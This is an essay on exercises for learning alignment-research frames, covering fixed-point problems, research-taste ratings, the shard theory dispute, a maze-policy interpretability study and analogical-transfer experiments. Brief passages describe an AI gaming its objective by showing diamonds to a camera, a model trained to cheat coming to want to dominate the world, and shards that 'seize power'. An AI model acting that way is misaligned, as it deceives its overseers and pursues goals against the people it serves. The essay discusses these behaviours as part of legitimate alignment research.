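Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* are a few dozen questions rated one to three stars for difficulty. Vivek Hebbar wrote a shorter list of open problems in 2022, partly to select applicants for MATS. Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018) introduces several sets of mathematical problems as preparation for agent foundations. Raymond Arnold's *Solve Thinking Physics* turns a physics textbook into reasoning practice. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) is about choosing good research problems.

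They differ in whether they give the solver a frame and in how the solver finds out about mistakes.

| Exercises | Who supplies the frame | Where correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | Mostly the author, through the order of the problems | The proof works or has a gap |
| Arnold | The solver | The answer in the textbook |
| Ngo | Sometimes the author, sometimes the solver | Known answers to a few questions, otherwise other readers |
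| Hebbar | Mostly the solver | The solver's attempt to write a program, then expert judges |
| Olah | The solver | A mentor's ratings, or other people's results |

### A proof or a gap

Garrabrant's first problem is about a row of points, each joined to the next by an edge. Every point is blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green. The solver has to show that an odd number of edges join points of different colours. From left to right, the colour changes only at these edges, and it must change an odd number of times to go from blue to green.

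Later problems extend this idea to prove that certain functions have a fixed point, a value that the function leaves unchanged. For example, every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has one. If the endpoints are excluded, f(x) = x/2 is a counterexample, because its only fixed point is 0. A solver whose proof never uses the endpoints can therefore tell that the proof contains a mistake. Readers can find mistakes too, and one person who posted a proof agreed that an objection invalidated it.

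The eighth problem also gives the solver a chance to recognise a frame. They have to find a family of functions that changes continuously, but from which nobody can continuously pick out one fixed point. The bistable system from the *Framing Practicum* provides an answer. Let

f(x) = x + 0.05(x − x³ − c)

for x between −2 and 2. The fixed points are the system's resting states. When c = −1 there is only one, at about 1.32, and when c = 1 there is only one, at about −1.32. Someone who follows the upper one as c increases loses it at c ≈ 0.385 and has to jump. Nothing in the problem mentions bistability, but a solver who thinks of it can check the answer with a little algebra.

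Garrabrant's set also comes with an explanation of the ideas behind it. *Fixed Point Discussion* divides the theorems into topological, diagonal and iterative ones, and notes that the topological ones prove that a fixed point exists without finding it. It warns at the start that reading it first will make the exercises much less valuable. Solvers can write down what they think the theorems have in common, then use the discussion as an answer key. They can't test themselves on the threefold division, though, because the titles of the exercises already reveal it.

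A correct proof can't show that fixed points are a good way to think about AI. The exercises on agent foundations in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* have the same limitation. The materials, which include solutions, were published in May 2026 for a month-long course aimed at mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. One argument in them is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources through a cycle of trades, so any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function. A reader objected that the course didn't mention a well-known argument against this. A student could complete every proof correctly but misjudge which agents the theorem describes.

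Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (2025) suits someone who only wants to learn the field's usual frames. It has its own workbook, but it takes 75 minutes, which is hardly enough time for repeated attempts at an exercise.

### Answers at the back of the book

One of the problems Arnold recommends from the textbook *Thinking Physics* is called "The Expansion of Nothing". Someone heats a metal disc with a hole in the middle until the metal expands by 1 percent. Does the hole get bigger, smaller or stay the same? It gets bigger, because the disc grows like an enlarged photograph, with everything in proportion, so a 10-centimetre hole becomes a 10.1-centimetre hole. Many people think the hole shrinks because they imagine the metal expanding into it. The arithmetic is trivial once the solver has the right frame, and the solver can check the answer in the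 book.

Arnold has people think alone for 20 minutes, discuss the problem with a friend for 20, and spend another 20 working out how they could have solved it better. Before looking at the answer, they write down a probability for every option, so they can't tell themselves afterwards that they more or less knew it. Arnold later added the goal of predicting which concept a problem was meant to teach. This is the most useful part for framing practice because it directly tests whether people can recognise the relevant concept.

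In *Rationality Research Report*, Arnold estimates that it took 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better. The goal was to be right 95 percent of the time, and Arnold got one of the five questions on the final test wrong. Five questions are too few to tell whether Arnold reached that goal. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of answering all five correctly, and someone who is right 95 percent of the time has nearly a one-in-four chance of missing at least one.

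A few of Ngo's questions also have known answers. One describes an old study in which researchers kept insects in separate groups and repeatedly selected the smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. The solver has to predict what happened, and one who recognises a selection incentive will ask what else makes a group small. The solver can then check the prediction against the result, which was that adults ate more eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding.

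An answer key only helps if the solver understands it. Ngo asks why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve alignment. One reader looked up the linked answer and had great difficulty seeing how it related to the question.

### Open questions

Most of Ngo's questions have no answer key. One of the one-star exercises is to estimate how much information different kinds of human feedback convey to an AI system, how this might change during training, and how it compares with writing a reward function as a program. The exercise already frames feedback as an information channel, but the solver still has to decide what the information is about.

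A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, and a ranking of four gives at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A reward program of 1,000 bytes can contain 8,000 bits, as much as thousands of choices. It is harder to work out how the amount of information changes during training. Suppose the two answers become so similar that the human's choice is effectively a coin toss. Shannon's formula H gives one bit for a fair coin, so the feedback would seem most informative when the human can no longer judge.

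The mistake is to count information about the human's choice instead of information about the answers. If either answer is equally likely to be better, and the human picks the better one with probability p, the choice conveys only

I = 1 − H(p).

This is 0.53 bits if the human is right 90 percent of the time and zero if they are guessing. But a solver who stopped at the first formula would get no warning.

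Hebbar's second problem leaves more of the framing to the solver. Given a computer with unlimited speed and memory, they have to describe how to build an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. The obvious approach is to run every possible plan through a model of the world and choose the one that produces the most diamond. This requires a function that measures the amount of diamond in a predicted world. If the model learned from camera images, it may predict only further images, and the winning plan could be to hold a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. To avoid this, the solver has to stop thinking of diamond as something the AI sees and identify what corresponds to it inside the model, which may not represent atoms in any recognisable way.

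Hebbar wants detailed pseudocode because descriptions in words often hide how hard it is to specify a component. This gives some immediate feedback, since a solver who writes "count the diamonds" but can't fill in the function has found a difficulty without anyone's help. But pseudocode doesn't help someone who can't get started, as happened to Rohan in a similar exercise at MATS. A program that looks complete may also fail, and then the solver depends on expert judges, who can't run it either.

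### What a mentor's rating is worth

Olah thinks research taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. He suggests that researchers list their ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss any ratings they still disagree with after thinking them over. This gives worse feedback than testing the ideas, but much more of it. When someone else tries an idea they have had, researchers can also compare the results with what they expected.

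An experiment gives some idea of how much worse mentors' ratings are. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, hardly more often than by chance. After they discussed their scores in pairs, the judgements they felt strongly confident about agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 68 percent of the time.

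If one proposal is really better and each researcher independently picks it with probability p, two researchers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53 percent then corresponds to p ≈ 0.62, and 68 percent to p = 0.8. A quick rating is therefore weak evidence, and the discussion may be the more valuable half of Olah's exercise, though it is easy to skip. These proposals were for empirical research, and theorists may well agree even less often.

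AI models are not yet a good replacement. Baig and colleagues also tested models on 92 pairs of proposals that researchers found easier to agree on. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

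Someone who replied to the LessWrong question criticised relying on outside opinion at all, comparing researchers who don't trust their own judgement to a pianist who looks at a parent after every note to see whether it was beautiful. This is a good reason for researchers to write down their own rating and explain it before seeing the mentor's, so that they can use the mentor's rating to test their judgement rather than replace it.

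Another approach is to bring many mentors together. AFFINE ran its first seminar near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, and *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* lists at least a dozen mentors. The organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, describes the seminar as an intensive retreat based on peer tutoring and "focused on frame-finding". Participants can get several opinions on the same frame, which helps when each opinion is this noisy.

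### Using a paper as the answer key

Another reply suggested an exercise that doesn't need a mentor. The researcher reads only a paper's abstract, tries to answer the paper's question, and then compares the attempt with the paper, noting possible improvements and disagreements. Chess players do something similar when they cover up a master's moves and guess the next one.

The TASTE study is a good example. Someone who knows only that it tests whether AI models can judge research proposals might plan to have researchers choose the better of two proposals and count how often a model agrees. They would then read in the paper that the researchers hardly agreed with each other. Their plan relied on the researchers' choices being correct, but Baig and colleagues treated those choices as noisy measurements and had to make them more reliable before testing any models.

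Abstracts often reveal the method, so it helps to have a colleague or a language model rewrite the abstract as a question that leaves the method out. The solver should also write down which variables they would measure and what result they expect, since a vague plan will seem to match almost any paper.

A paper is less reliable than a textbook. It shows one approach that worked, usually without the ones its authors abandoned, and the solver's frame may be better than the paper's. When the two frames differ, the solver can look for a case where they lead to different predictions. Even so, someone who does the exercise twice a week gets about a hundred comparisons a year.

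### Writing an exercise on information channels

Researchers can also write exercises on whatever concept they are studying. The first part can follow the practicum format, but the writer should add a way for solvers to find their own mistakes.

1. **Define the concept so that something fails to qualify.** In a channel, what one sees at one end depends on what happened at the other.
2. **Describe the sign to look for.** Someone looks at one thing to learn about another that they can't see.
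3. **Give an example and a near miss.** A car's fuel warning light is a channel. An inspector who announces every visit and always reports "no faults" looks like one, but the ministry would get the same report from a dangerous factory as from a safe one.
4. **Have the solver find three new cases.**
5. **Add a question that can rule a case out.** Here it is, "If something else had happened at the far end, what would look different at this end?" If the answer is "nothing", the solver needs another case.
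6. **Add a problem with a known answer, preferably one that catches a common mistake.**

For the last step, the writer can use the mentors. Suppose that a mentor picks the better of two proposals 62 percent of the time at first and 80 percent after a discussion. How much information does each verdict give about which proposal is better? Someone who confuses the verdict with the proposals will calculate H(0.62) = 0.96 and H(0.8) = 0.72 bits and conclude that discussion makes mentors less informative. The correct answers are 1 − H(p), or about 0.04 and 0.28 bits, so one verdict after a discussion gives as much information as six or seven initial verdicts.

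So far the solver knows that every case is about channels. To practise noticing which frame fits a problem, they can wait a week and then mix these problems with some on equilibrium, selection and other concepts, with the titles removed. They write down which frame they would use before calculating. The answer key should give the conclusion as well as the frame, because more than one frame may work. In the inspector case, a solver might think of incentives, since the factory has a strong reason to clean up before an announced visit. That is a good answer if it leads them to see that the report contains no information about ordinary days.

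Someone who writes an exercise already knows which frame fits, so they can't use it to test themselves. Two researchers can solve this by swapping exercises. Arnold writes both training exercises and tests, and worries about teaching to the test, even unintentionally. Arnold would like others to write questions from fields Arnold knows nothing about.

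## Telling a useful frame from a relabelling

A solver can do well in every exercise on a frame and still have learned only new words for something they already knew. A biologist raised this worry under the comparative advantage exercise in *Framing Practicum*, which treats a system as a set of parts that trade one goal for another at different ratios, like Fruit Co's orchards. The biologist's example was that stem cells can turn into many kinds of cell but need a lot of resources to mature fully, while partly specialised cells need fewer resources but can turn into fewer kinds.

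### Are hormones prices?

The biologist thought that the body coordinates these cells much as a command economy would, with signals that control what each one does, and wondered whether it ever offers cells rewards instead. Wentworth replied that markets use signals too, in the form of prices. Many hormones act like prices because they signal that some resource is scarce or abundant, and different organs respond differently. For the comparison with a market to hold, the organs only need to keep shifting work between them until they all trade one goal for another at the same ratio, and no cell has to want anything or receive a reward.

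The biologist liked the analogy, but worked in a lab where everyone thought of the body as a control system, a machine that uses feedback to regulate itself. The lab was large, old and world-class, so its members had probably kept this frame because it worked. The biologist asked what an economic frame could predict, or lead them to try in an experiment, beyond "repackaging known mechanisms", but nobody in the thread answered.

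A useful frame has to add something to the explanation we already have. For example, blood sugar rises after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, and muscles take up more glucose. Between meals, insulin falls and muscles burn more fat, while the brain keeps using glucose because it takes up most of it without insulin. A control engineer would call this a feedback loop. Describing insulin as a price signal, so that high insulin means "glucose is cheap today", adds nothing to that explanation.

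But Wentworth's frame also implies that organs should end up with equal trade-off ratios. If muscle gives up one unit of energy to save a gram of glucose and the liver gives up two, the body could save the same glucose for less energy by shifting some of the saving from the liver to muscle. A physiologist could try to measure these ratios, and a large, lasting difference would count against the frame. The feedback loop gives no reason to compare them. The economic frame also makes the brain look like a customer who ignores the price, which raises the question of what the brain would lose by using less glucose when the price rises.

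The biologist had already used a related idea, that specialisation increases with the size of the market, to make a prediction. If the idea applies to cells, larger organisms should have more diverse cells, even within the same organ. Someone could check this by counting cell types in the livers of mice and whales.

### What a frame should add

Wentworth's criteria for a correct and useful frame, together with the biologist's questions, suggest four things to ask about a new one:

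- Does it let people ignore something they would otherwise have to consider?
- Does it raise a question they hadn't asked?
- Does it predict an observation?
- Does it bring in a method from somewhere else?

Information theory does all four. It gave cable designers something to ignore and a new question to ask, it predicted that no code would beat a channel's capacity, and a code that protects a telephone signal can also protect data on a disk. Most frames do less, and a frame that clearly does just one of these things can still be worth learning, but a frame that does none of them is a relabelling.

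One LessWrong commenter objected that "frame" is itself a relabelling, asking whether Wentworth was just talking about important truths and their consequences. But an engineer who accepts Shannon's theorems as true still has to decide whether to design the cable and the encoder separately, and "frame" is a useful word for that decision.

### The dispute over shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner introduced shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people and AI systems come to value things. A shard is a part of a neural network, biological or artificial, that influences behaviour in certain situations. According to LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, when a shard leads to reward, learning strengthens the circuits behind it, so it is more likely to activate in similar situations. A baby who gets juice by grabbing a pouch becomes more likely to grab the next one, and later learns to turn round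 for a pouch that is out of sight. Eventually the baby has many shards, for juice, for friendly adults and so on, which compete to influence its plans.

The simplest check for relabelling is to put the old word back. Anthis (2022) tried this in *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* and found that "value" could replace "shard" in the main post with very little loss of meaning. Two other central posts didn't use "shard" at all. Anthis concluded that the project was mostly developing a language in which someone might later state a theory. Such work can be worthwhile. For example, Judea Pearl's causal diagrams let researchers state causal claims clearly enough to test them.

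Turner replied that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake, but that the theory did make informal predictions. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes with a red exit somewhere in the right half. Turner expected it to develop one tendency to go right and another to go to red things, and to follow either competently depending on what it saw, rather than pursue a single fixed goal in every maze.

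*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea on an existing network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team chose the network because it was already known to do this, and investigated whether features of the maze determined which goal it pursued.

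The team looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse comes to a fork. Always guessing that it goes to the cheese would be right 71.4 percent of the time. Using three distances in each maze, the team could predict the choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, or 38 percent fewer errors. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and it mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. Someone planning a route would care only about the steps, because a mouse can't walk through walls. Being drawn to cheese that looks close is more like a reflex, as we would expect from shard theory.

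The team also found that 11 of the 128 channels at that point in the network track the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes. Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse somewhere else.

In March 2024, Ngo complained that shard theory wasn't a theory or even a hypothesis. Ngo thought it basically restated what many machine learning researchers already assumed, that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Ngo wanted an account of how heuristics combine into parts that pursue goals more and more consistently, as when ordinary concern for other people grows into a utilitarian's effort to maximise everyone's welfare. Another researcher thought the theory began with simple reflexes and ended with shards that negotiate like rational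 agents, without explaining how one became the other. On this view, the mystery the theory was supposed to solve reappears on a smaller scale in the shards.

Turner denied ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail, but admitted to burning out before getting past the introductory material. Turner also didn't think "heuristics" covered the same idea, because people who use the word usually seem to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, while shard theory is about how such rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence. It had also seemed more important to Turner to find out whether real networks develop several goals that depend on context, and Turner cited the maze results on this point.

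Those results are good evidence that the frame was useful. It led to a question about the network that had a measurable answer, and Turner has said that the project would not have happened without the frame. But "a set of heuristics" fits the results just as well, so they don't answer Ngo's objection. Answering it would take a prediction about how heuristics combine, and Turner never finished that part of the theory.

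### Since 2024

The dispute has not moved much since then. Of the 54 posts that LessWrong lists under shard theory, only nine are from after March 2024. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* tries to reopen the discussion now that models write out their reasoning. It quotes a list by LawrenceC, another LessWrong user, that divides the theory into nine theses. The thesis that agents are well modelled as collections of shards is a frame. Someone can keep this frame and still reject two of the other theses, which are hypotheses. One is that developers can reliably shape a system's final values by changing its schedule of rewards. The other is that "goal misgeneralization", the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, like the mouse's trips to the corner, is not a problem for alignment.

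A commenter on the same post argued that shard theory describes current models fairly well but may stop doing so as they get smarter, because it doesn't rule out a system becoming coherent enough to maximise one goal. The person who had asked the question wasn't sure this was an objection, since another of the nine theses is that "agentic shards will seize power". If the theory allows both a divided agent and a unified one, observing either is no evidence for it unless the theory also predicts when one turns into the other.

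*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes language models' expressed values as fluid, because changes in the prompt pull them towards whatever the situation suggests. Shard theory predicts something like this, but so would anyone familiar with framing effects in people. A proper test of the theory would use the rewards a model received in training to predict which prompts bring out which values.

### Crystals and characters

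In *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, Hallgren (2025) adds a second frame, crystal formation, to the shard frame. A cooling metal usually solidifies as many small crystals, or grains, which start growing at different points and meet at boundaries. In Hallgren's glossary, grain boundaries correspond to the borders between shards, temperature to the learning rate or the amount of noise, and reheating to fine-tuning. Hallgren uses the analogy to ask how shards form, and expects inconsistent behaviour to cluster at the borders between them.

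The post offers no way to find a boundary except by looking for inconsistent behaviour, so its claim that behaviour is inconsistent at boundaries can't fail. Taking the glossary more literally gives a better test. Slow cooling produces fewer and larger grains, so a network whose learning rate falls slowly should have fewer and larger shards, and behave more consistently, than one whose learning rate falls quickly. The plainer idea that early learning shapes later learning doesn't predict this difference, which someone could test on small networks.

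Commenters looked for ways the comparison fails. A crystal grows by taking material from its surroundings, but a person can use the same fact in two incompatible systems of belief. Crystallisation also creates less order than Hallgren suggests. When gold solidifies, its entropy falls by 9.3 joules per mole per kelvin, which is only about 1.6 bits per atom.

An Anthropic frame for language models makes more difference to what developers do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to play many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper applies this to an odd result, in which training a model to cheat could also make it want to dominate the world, but not if the developers explicitly asked it to cheat. On this account, a character who cheats unasked is probably malicious, while one who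 cheats on request may not be, much as a child can play a bully on stage without becoming one.

It is easier to explain a known result than to predict a new one. But the frame also suggests adding better AI role models to the training data, which a developer who thinks only about rewards would have no particular reason to try.

### Holding on to a bad frame

People with a favourite frame tend to draw the same conclusion from it whatever the problem. Someone who sees incentives everywhere will want to change the rewards in a badly run hospital, an unhappy marriage and a neural network that fails to find the cheese in a maze. One of the shard theorists warned that analogies with humans can lead to opposite conclusions about AI, depending on whether they start from how people pursue their goals or from how they care about each other. An analogy is reliable only if the same mechanism produces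 the result in both cases. An electronic circuit can simulate a spring because roughly the same differential equations govern both. People who are forcing a frame usually can't name that mechanism, or a similar case that the frame doesn't fit.

Moving the boundary of the system can also make a frame fit, and this is often legitimate, as when the solver left cooking out of lunch. In *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, tailcalled (2024) moves it a long way, placing the important shards in the world around a language model instead of inside the network. But tailcalled also suggests studying them by connecting different models to the same surroundings and seeing how each one channels the shards. If everything changed with each new model, it would be hard to argue that the shards were outside. Moving the boundary is more suspicious when someone does it only after a prediction has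 failed.

The maze team faced a mild version of this problem. Moving the cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing the 11 channels, so they inferred that the network had other cheese-seeking circuits. They were probably right, but a shard theorist can explain away almost any such shortfall by assuming there is another undiscovered shard.

The mazes also show how easy it is to collect confirming cases. Someone who believed that the mouse simply wanted cheese could have found about 3,600 examples among the 5,000 mazes without ever looking for failures. In the experiment on the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues also took activity from mazes where the cheese was in the same place, which should have made no difference. It changed the mouse's most likely move 11 percent of the time, so the channels must respond a little to something besides the cheese. Before publishing their first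 results, the team had also invited readers to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, including that the network had only one goal.

Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside AI models, gave up a frame they had shared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how they tried to map a model's activity onto features with clear meanings. Different teams made different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

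The comparison with simpler methods matters most here, because without it researchers could have gone on finding plausible features for years. Anyone who adopts a frame can write down at the start which rival it has to beat and what result would make them drop it. If they can't think of such a result, they will probably never drop the frame.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

The researcher who advises restating a problem in the languages of several fields also suggests, in the same March 2026 post, ordering tests by how much effort they take. Thought experiments come first because they take almost none. Then one looks for real cases of the pattern, tries to explain the idea to someone in another field, and states what would falsify it. If the idea survives, one tests it in a small simulation, where it has to produce predictions, and finally by building something in the real world.

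Running the quickest tests first can save a lot of time. Suppose a theorist has ten candidate frames. A thought experiment takes ten minutes per frame and eliminates six. Looking for existing cases takes two hours per frame and eliminates two of the remaining four. Simulating the last two takes 80 hours each. The total is about 170 hours, compared with 800 for simulating all ten.

But quick tests can also eliminate good frames. If a good frame has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the two quick tests, and the results are independent, it reaches the simulation only 64 percent of the time. Explaining an idea to outsiders is a particularly risky test, since even some of Shannon's colleagues didn't find information theory very useful. When an explanation fails, the theorist should first look for a better example. It is safer to discard a frame that contradicts a well-documented case.

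### When several frames agree

The researcher also argues that a theorist who looks at a problem from enough independent angles can tell whether they are seeing something real. This is correct if the angles really are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a frame supports 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. One supporting frame doubles the odds to 2:1, or 67 percent, and three independent supporting frames raise the odds to 8:1, or 89 percent. If two of the three only repeat what the other implies, the figure stays at 67 percent.

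A famous example of real independence comes from physics. In 1913 Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a mole, based on phenomena as different as the motion of particles in water, radioactivity and the blue of the sky. They were all between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The methods could have gone wrong in different ways, so it would have been a remarkable coincidence if they had all been off by the same amount.

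Alignment theorists' frames are seldom this independent. Many theorists read the same forum, and some had the same mentors. Hallgren started from shard theory, so we should expect crystals and shards to fit together. The researcher gives another example, without treating it as a problem: definitions of an agent in biology and in AI both go back to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. That shared origin is a good reason to expect methods to carry over between the fields, but also a reason to give their agreement less weight.

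Mathematically equivalent frames, such as Newton's forces and the path of least action, must give the same answers, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence that gravity really works that way. Before counting agreement as evidence, a theorist should look for a question on which the two frames could have given different answers. If there isn't one, they are the same frame in different words. It also helps to ask someone who hasn't read the same posts how they would model the problem, before showing them any frames.

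### A wrong shared frame or none

Without a shared frame, researchers have to keep defending their choices and find it hard to pick projects that complement one another. A commenter on Wentworth's post about shared frames suggested that even a wrong frame could be worth sharing if it wasn't too wrong, because it would make the problem manageable and let colleagues talk to each other. Wentworth agreed, especially for cases where nobody knows the right frame yet.

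How much risk is acceptable depends on what people do with the results. Suppose a group produces 10 units of useful work a year without a shared frame, 15 with a correct one and none with a wrong one. It should then adopt a frame if the chance that it is wrong is below one third. But if people would also act on the wrong results and lose the equivalent of 35 units, as with the useless telephone cable, the break-even probability p is given by

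15(1 − p) − 35p = 10,

so p = 10 percent.

A research group that uses shard theory to decide what to measure in a maze risks a few months' work. A developer who released a powerful system on the view that "goal misgeneralization" is not a problem could do far more damage, and would be better off with colleagues who still disagreed. A research group can get most of the benefit of a shared frame while a few members keep working outside it. The reader who replied to Wentworth sensibly added that people should acknowledge when they are using a frame because it is useful, not because there is strong evidence for it.

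## What experiments say about whether the skill transfers

A theorist may have a good frame and still not know whether framing exercises helped them find it. Finding out would require comparing people who did the exercises with similar people who didn't. Wentworth's accounts of the apprenticeship and the MATS training contain no such comparison. The closest evidence comes from psychologists, who have tested for more than forty years whether people can apply a solution from one situation to another that looks nothing like it.

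### A fortress and a tumour

In the best-known of these experiments, people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down many roads so that they arrive at the same time. Later, the same people try to solve a medical problem. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they do damage only where they meet.

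In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students these problems under various conditions. The hint was only that an earlier story might help.

| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story memorised along with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |
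| Story memorised along with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Story in front of them, with a hint | 47 | 76% |

The students who got no hint still remembered the general's story. The 15 who had memorised three stories recalled about 34 of its 43 points, compared with 32 in the group with a hint. But 12 of the 15 said it had never occurred to them to use any of the stories.

As Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain, if people do better with a hint than without one, they must have trouble retrieving the earlier case by themselves. This is Wentworth's trigger, and the rates give a rough measure of it. Let n be the chance that a student notices the connection and a the chance that they can use the story once they know it is relevant. Then

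solution rate without a hint ≈ n × a,

while the rate with a hint is about a. For the students who memorised three stories, n ≈ 0.20/0.92 ≈ 0.22. For those who memorised only one, n ≈ 0.41/0.76 ≈ 0.54. The lower figure may still be too high, because two of the three successful students said they hadn't considered the stories.

Pedone et al. (2001) report that in this line of research, typically about 10 percent of people solve the problem without a story, 30 percent solve it with one, and another 50 percent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. So Wentworth seems right that noticing is the hard part, at least for students and when the solution is this simple.

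### Keeping a problem in mind

Wentworth's own method relied on keeping a list of unsolved problems in mind. Gick and Holyoak tested whether people who are already stuck on a problem notice a solution when they come across it. They had 20 students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes, read and recall the general's story, and then return to the problem. Two students solved it before the story and another 35 percent did so afterwards, which was no better than the 41 percent among students who had read the story first.

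Having an open problem at the back of one's mind is apparently not enough. Wentworth makes a deliberate habit of going through the list and asking whether the new technique fits each problem, which serves the same purpose as the hint. A framing exercise could likewise end with the solver spending five minutes trying the frame on a list of their own unsolved problems.

In the same experiments, students who had the general's story in front of them proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, compared with 2.1 in the group without a story. Only 2 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28 percent in the other group. A good case had led them to stop looking, so someone with a real problem should write down their own ideas before trying a frame on it.

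The other warning is about cases that people make up themselves, as in the *Framing Practicum*. In one experiment, 45 students worked out for themselves what the general should do. Twenty-two came up with the idea of small groups on different roads, but only 9 went on to solve the tumour problem, even with encouragement to use their first answer. Some of their versions left out the requirement that everyone arrive at once. In another 24 answers, the general sent small groups down a single road, one after another. Ten of the students who gave these answers then suggested spreading the rays out over time, which doesn't work because the healthy tissue gets the same total dose as the tumour. The students chose their own answers, so this is only a correlation, but it is a good reason to weed out wrong examples before using any as a model.

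### Two stories instead of one

Studying a single story harder does not seem to help people much. In Gick and Holyoak's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), students gained little from summarising the story, or from being given the underlying principle or a diagram with it. Comparing two stories worked better. Students who described what the stories had in common often arrived at a general version of the solution, and those with better descriptions were more likely to solve the tumour problem.

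Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing two stories from the effect of just reading them. In the second story, a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at once. All the students summarised both stories, but only some had to write down how the stories were similar. Each group had 19 students.

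| | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the two stories | 47% | 68% |
| Read both without comparing | 16% | 74% |

Once they had a hint, the students who had not compared the stories did at least as well as those who had, so comparison helped only with noticing. By the rough formula above, n was about 0.69 for those who compared and 0.22 for those who didn't.

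This is the best argument for changing the usual framing exercise. A solver who lists three stable equilibria one after another is much like a student who reads two stories and summarises each. The solver may well be able to use the frame if someone mentions it, but the exercise leaves out the step that helped people think of it unprompted.

### Thirty minutes and a questionnaire

However, this advantage is easily lost. In their next experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak had some students compare two stories. After half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study, 11 percent of these students solved the tumour problem without a hint, as did 10 percent of those who hadn't compared the stories. After a week, the figures were 7 and 6 percent. With a hint, the figures for the half-hour groups still rose to 71 and 58 percent. Students did hardly worse after a week than after half an hour, so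 the change of setting probably mattered more than the passage of time.

An alignment researcher who does an exercise on Monday and needs the frame in a meeting on Thursday is much more like these students than like those who tried the tumour problem right after the stories.

The students had often compared the wrong things, such as the hero who saved the day in both stories. So Catrambone and Holyoak asked more specific questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method in each story, including why everyone had to arrive at the same time. They also added a third case, about an aquarium, and reworded the tumour problem to say that the rays must reach the tumour "all at once". In the last experiment, 23 students took this longer training, and 17 of them (74 percent) solved the problem without a hint when they came back a week later.

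With so few students, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54 to 87 percent. The experiment also had no untrained group, only the much lower rates from the earlier experiments to compare with, and it's unclear which of the changes made the difference. The rewording makes the result harder to apply, because real problems don't come with the important feature spelled out. But the rewording alone doesn't explain the result. Among students trained on the same day, 10 percent solved the reworded problem after answering only general comparison questions, compared with 53 percent of those given the specific questions and the aquarium.

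Ten of the 12 students who solved the aquarium problem themselves found the answer to the tumour problem a week later, as did 7 of the 11 who read the aquarium problem with its solution. This is not a clear difference, so exercise writers can supply worked cases instead of requiring solvers to work out every case themselves.

### Negotiators and classrooms

Comparison also helps with more practical problems, such as negotiation. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation to novices. One strategy in this research is the contingent contract, in which two sides who disagree about the future let the terms depend on what happens. Suppose a seller thinks a machine has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in its first year, while the buyer thinks the chance is 40 percent. A promise to refund $1,000 if it breaks down that year costs the seller $100 on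 average, by the seller's estimate, and is worth $400 to the buyer. If the buyer pays $250 extra for the promise, each side expects to gain $150.

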